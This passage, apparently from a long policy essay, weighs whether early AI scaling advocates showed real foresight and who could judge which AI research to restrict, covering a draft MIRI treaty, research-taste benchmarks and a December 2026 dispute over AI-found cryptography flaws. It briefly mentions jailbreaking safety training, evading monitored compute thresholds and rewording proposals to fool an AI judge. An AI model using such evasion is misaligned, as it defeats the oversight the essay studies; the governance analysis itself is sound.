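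Outsiders can do little to check the result, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured its own progress. Agents also still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But OpenAI's staff evidently found the systems useful. In July, Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

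OpenAI met its date, but the forecast was partly a plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program". A company makes success more likely when it commits its researchers and chips to a goal. OpenAI deserves credit for judging that the goal was achievable, but an outsider who made the same forecast without being able to influence the result would deserve more.

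Forecasts that scaling would succeed have the same problem, because the people who made them also arranged to build the larger models. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI raised money in 2019 because it had worked out scaling laws and needed to scale. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, and his own company has helped to drive that increase.

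Money could determine whether and when someone built GPT-3, but it could not make the model good at learning from examples. The believers helped bring about the jump they predicted, which weakens their claim to have foreseen its date more than their claim that a larger model would be better. It is also hard to judge their choice of language models, because nobody gave the rival approaches of 2019 a comparable budget, and with one they might also have succeeded.

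Even people who firmly expect rapid AI progress limit how much they spend on it. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had a hunch, at about 50-50 odds, that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, but he would not buy computing as if revenue were certain to follow immediately. A developer has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he calculated that buying $1 trillion of computing a year could bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue reached only $800 billion.

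### One belief in several organisations

Some of the same people recognised the importance of scale at Baidu, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei worked at all three, and Jared Kaplan went from OpenAI's work on scaling laws to Anthropic. Counting the organisations separately would therefore count some people's judgement two or three times.

The two best-known believers, Sutskever and Amodei, were not independent for long either. Their agreement when they met in 2015 is some evidence that they had reached similar views by different routes. Sutskever then influenced Amodei, who told Patel that he later formalised many of the ideas about scaling himself. Their agreement at OpenAI in 2018 adds little evidence, because they had been colleagues for years by then.

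OpenAI as an organisation adopted the belief in scale as its researchers' results came in, rather than starting with it. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had no product plan in 2015 and did not really appreciate how expensive the computers would have to become. He described the early years as "stumbling in the dark". Anthropic's founders took the belief in scale with them when they left OpenAI.

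### The case for concentrated foresight

A small, connected group of researchers held a view that informed peers were still disputing in print in 2020. They had a reason for this view and extended it far beyond the models they had already built. Several then left good jobs to pursue it.

Their misses on other subjects do not cancel this out, because most of those questions mattered far less than the future of scaling. Being right about one question that important can be more useful than being right about fifty small ones. They had also measured a trend in several fields before betting that it would continue, so their claim was not a blind guess like those in the luck calculation. People who hold a correct belief naturally take it with them when they change jobs, so the movement of staff from OpenAI to Anthropic is compatible with real insight.

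### The case against it

These hits amount to one correct belief, shared by people who talked to one another, and it is famous because it came true. Their record on other questions is much weaker. Sutskever expected quick success in robotics and self-play, OpenAI's staff misjudged ChatGPT, and Amodei expected progress on code too soon and underestimated his own company's growth. If their general judgement were far better than other people's, it should have helped on those questions too.

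They also had advantages their critics lacked. Baidu and OpenAI gave them the chips to see the trend early, and later their employers gave them private results and the money to extend it. Without a record of equally confident researchers whose theories failed, we can't tell how much of the believers' success came from good reasoning and how much from having worked on the trend that happened to continue.

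The evidence supports crediting the researchers with judgement on one question, whether larger models would keep improving. It gives much less reason to prefer their forecasts about dates, products or the public's response, where they made large errors despite inside knowledge.

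## Who could judge which research will matter

A government that wants to slow AI can limit chips or research. It can state a limit on chips as a number, but to limit algorithmic research, meaning work on methods that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, someone would have to decide which projects would raise capability before they are published or even finished. A regulator would have to judge thousands of projects that other people had chosen, whereas the researchers who were right about scaling had judged one line of research that they worked on themselves.

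### A draft treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with such a limit, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

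The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a run of that size would need approval and monitoring.

Better methods would steadily weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the lower threshold would match today's runs at the upper one after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. Progress can also come in a single step, as with the Transformer, which by the same estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

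The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

It exempts work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if the work does not advance general abilities. A regulator could recognise chip research by its subject. To judge research on training methods, the regulator would have to estimate the size of an effect that perhaps nobody has measured yet.

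A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would make these decisions. It would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning countries must monitor it, or prohibited. It would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and revise the definitions. Each country would have an agency to penalise violations and give researchers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. To detect secret work, the division could arrange interviews with former AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

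The precedents they give involved less guesswork. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, but officials already knew that the weapons worked. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They could recognise the hazard from the materials involved, but a new way to train a network has no comparable sign of danger.

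The Transformer shows how hard the division's job would be. Google's researchers tested it mainly on translation, so an official in 2017 might well have approved it as work on a specific application. Scher and colleagues use the Transformer to argue that research needs restricting, but it also gives us reason to doubt that a regulator would know what to restrict.

The division could avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting all work on general training methods, whatever its prospects. This would require less foresight but stop far more harmless research. The draft expresses hope for a narrow restriction but acknowledges that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

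### Testing whether experts can pick the better idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. A judge read descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and had to say which had performed better on more benchmarks.

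To measure human performance, they chose 45 difficult pairs from five language-model topics and recruited five researchers for each topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the group's answer.

The experts picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as often as a coin toss. Wen and colleagues had also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and given it a tool for searching older papers. It was right on 29 of the same pairs (64.4%). Guessing at random would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this result alone is modest evidence of skill. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, however, the model was right 77% of the time, which luck can't explain.

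The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. An individual sided with the group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had guessed at random. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their answers to the same 45 pairs, which a regulator could not do in advance.

A regulator's staff could do better than these experts, because they could spend days on a proposal and ask for preliminary data. But they would need to predict how much an idea would raise capability, which is harder than predicting which of two ideas would score higher.

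The model's advantage came from training on past results. Models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. The trained model was 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas, so its score on published work may overstate how well it would judge new proposals. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat leading models at a similar task. The paper covers only language research, and its data may contain errors from the public leaderboards it used.

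Even a judge with 77% accuracy would be poor at choosing which projects to stop, because important projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 projects would sharply raise capability, and that the judge classifies 77% of each kind correctly. The judge would stop about 8 of the 10, along with about 228 of the other 990. Only about 3% of the stopped projects would be important, and two or three important ones would still go ahead.

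### Claude Opus 5.5 and the 24 experts

Researchers also need to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts.

Participants described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The participant then designed the next experiment and could use up to 40 hours of chip time in total. This arrangement separated judgement about experiments from skill at programming.

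The main measure was efficiency. If the best expert attempt takes 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model takes 10 to reach the same score, the model is twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results varied between tasks. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

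The tasks were tidier than most research because participants could quickly check each attempt against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a gain was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain.

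None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about who would recognise an unfamiliar idea.

In another test, closer to what a regulator would need, models predicted an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. But the models were predicting the result of the next experiment in a series, not a method's effect on later AI systems.

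### Good experiments and lasting methods

*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing which problems to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach them. The taste Claude Opus 5.5 showed was tactical, because Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems. A regulator would also have to work out what a method might lead to years later, when other people use it.

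One obstacle is that the method that does better in a small test may do worse at full size. The table compares two hypothetical methods by how far each one's loss is above the lowest achievable level.

| Compute | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A researcher with 10 units of compute would be right to use method A, but method B matters more in the long run. There is a clue in the first two rows, where ten times the compute reduces method B's figure by 17% and method A's by only 11%. A judge could notice this from results at several sizes, but not from a single winning score.

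A method's effect can also depend on later advances. Letting models think longer seems to have become useful only once they reached about the level of GPT-4, so a test on GPT-2 would have made the idea look worthless. Reinforcement learning had existed for decades before it became a major source of progress in language models.

This makes strategic taste hard to measure. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* tested whether models could predict which of 200 papers from early 2024 would gather citations fastest. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's effect on capability, because a new benchmark may attract many without improving any model, and a method that a company keeps secret attracts none.

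Another option is to ask experts which proposals look best. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. According to an exchange in the comments on *TASTE*, agreement was better than chance only after the researchers had discussed their choices. A review committee might likewise reach a consensus through discussion without becoming more accurate.

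### Comparing the possible judges

| Judge | Access to results | Conflicts of interest | Accuracy so far | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full, for their own work | Strong | Good on loss, poor on dates and public response | To owners, and to courts where the law requires reports |
| Academic reviewers | What authors submit | Rivalries and friendships | Experts were near chance on 45 pairs of ideas | Little, since most are anonymous |
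| Government bodies | What companies offer or the law demands | Security agencies may want the capability | Good at testing models, but surprised by the pace | To legislatures and courts, unless the work is secret |
| Panels of forecasters | Mostly public | Few | Usually too low on AI progress | Public scores, but no penalties |
| AI systems | What their operators supply | Developers build them | Best in direct tests, on narrow tasks | None, though outsiders can test them |

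AI systems did best in the direct tests, but relying on them alone would be risky. Wen and colleagues found that adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not mislead their system, but nobody in that test was trying to get a dangerous project approved. A developer with access to the system could reword a proposal until it passed. The leading models also come from the companies whose research they would be judging.

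Developers, by contrast, have excellent data but an obvious interest in the decision. Their bias is hard to correct because it can run in either direction. A company may play down a method to avoid a ban, or exaggerate its importance to impress investors or persuade officials to restrict its rivals. Developers can rule against their immediate interests, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical" and delayed parts of its release, but OpenAI wrote that threshold itself and could have changed it.

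Developers' conflict of interest is a good reason not to let them make the final decision, but a regulator can still use their measurements. Drug companies usually run trials of their own medicines, but regulators can review the plan in advance, examine the data and decide whether to approve the drug. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report results, then repeat a random sample of the experiments itself and punish false reports.

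Outsiders lack data partly for legal reasons, so changing the law can help. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models, sometimes before release. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The secrecy makes it hard to check whether those decisions were sound.

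But access does not guarantee good judgement, as the British institute's surprise at Astra shows. Interpreting unpublished research also takes rare expertise. Scher and colleagues put the number of people critical to leading AI development in the hundreds. A regulator would have to recruit from much the same group as the companies do, so some of its staff would be judging former colleagues or future employers.

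A government body is the best candidate to decide, because it can compel developers to hand over data and a court can review its actions. Since it should not rely on its own foresight, it could use trained models to help choose which projects to examine first, and check its judgement against predictions recorded by independent forecasters.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A dispute over code-breaking research shows how such decisions can go after a discovery has been made. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

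The NSA had reportedly asked for a pause weeks earlier. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. According to VandeHei, officials feared that China could steal the research, and it is unclear whether all the companies stopped. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies had instead restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

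*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust a code only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

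Her argument is strong for cryptography, because defenders who learn of a weakness can switch to a different code. It is weaker for research that makes AI more capable in general, where early knowledge may not provide a defence. Her point about containment applies to both, and is why MIRI's draft seeks worldwide participation.

Officials had an easier task here than the Research Controls division would have, because the weaknesses already existed and the NSA is expert in cryptography. Yet two government notices from 2 December described the threat differently. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.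 Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Still, a company deciding how quickly to act would have received mixed advice.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could use an unpublished weakness. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI. Officials could apply such rules to the whole field without predicting which project will succeed.

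### Designs that need less foresight

A regulator could require developers to forecast the result of each large training run before it starts, and to file the small-scale data behind the forecast. A developer could keep the forecast's text private by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. After the run, the regulator would compare the forecast with the result. Over several years, this would produce a complete record of hits and misses, which does not exist for the early believers in scaling.

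OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts show that registering predictions in advance can work, and AI may reduce the work involved. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 spend longer thinking between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. But registering a prediction does not stop a dangerous project, and predictions are least reliable for abilities that small models lack. If unexpectedly large gains led to investigations, developers could avoid being investigated by forecasting too high.

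A regulator would get earlier warning if developers had to report small-scale results. Developers would have to test promising methods at several sizes and report any that beat the existing method by a set margin. In the invented comparison above, the regulator would see that method B was improving faster before anyone paid for a large run. Similarly, MIRI's draft would require countries to make controlled research available to the Research Controls division.

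The regulator would receive many false alarms, because a company that runs thousands of experiments will see some large gains by chance. Requiring repeat runs would help but use more compute. A central collection of the best unpublished methods would also be a tempting target for spies. And a developer could escape the rule by never testing a method at the sizes that trigger a report.

A list of approved methods would reverse the burden of proof. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could check that medium-sized training runs use only listed methods, so they would not need to judge whether an unfamiliar method was important. But someone would still need foresight to decide which methods to add, and useful new ones could wait years for approval if officials feared being blamed for a mistake.

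Finally, the regulator could start a review when a developer reaches a reference score with a third of the compute previously needed, which is about a year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The Transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain would have passed that threshold. The regulator would need to compare results with a fixed starting point, because twelve improvements that each make training 10% more efficient would together make it about 3.1 times as efficient, though none would trigger a review alone.

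The review would come after the discovery, when several people already knew how to repeat it. If the trigger were set too high, someone might train a dangerous system before the review began, and Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before such a system exists. A trigger based only on loss would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.
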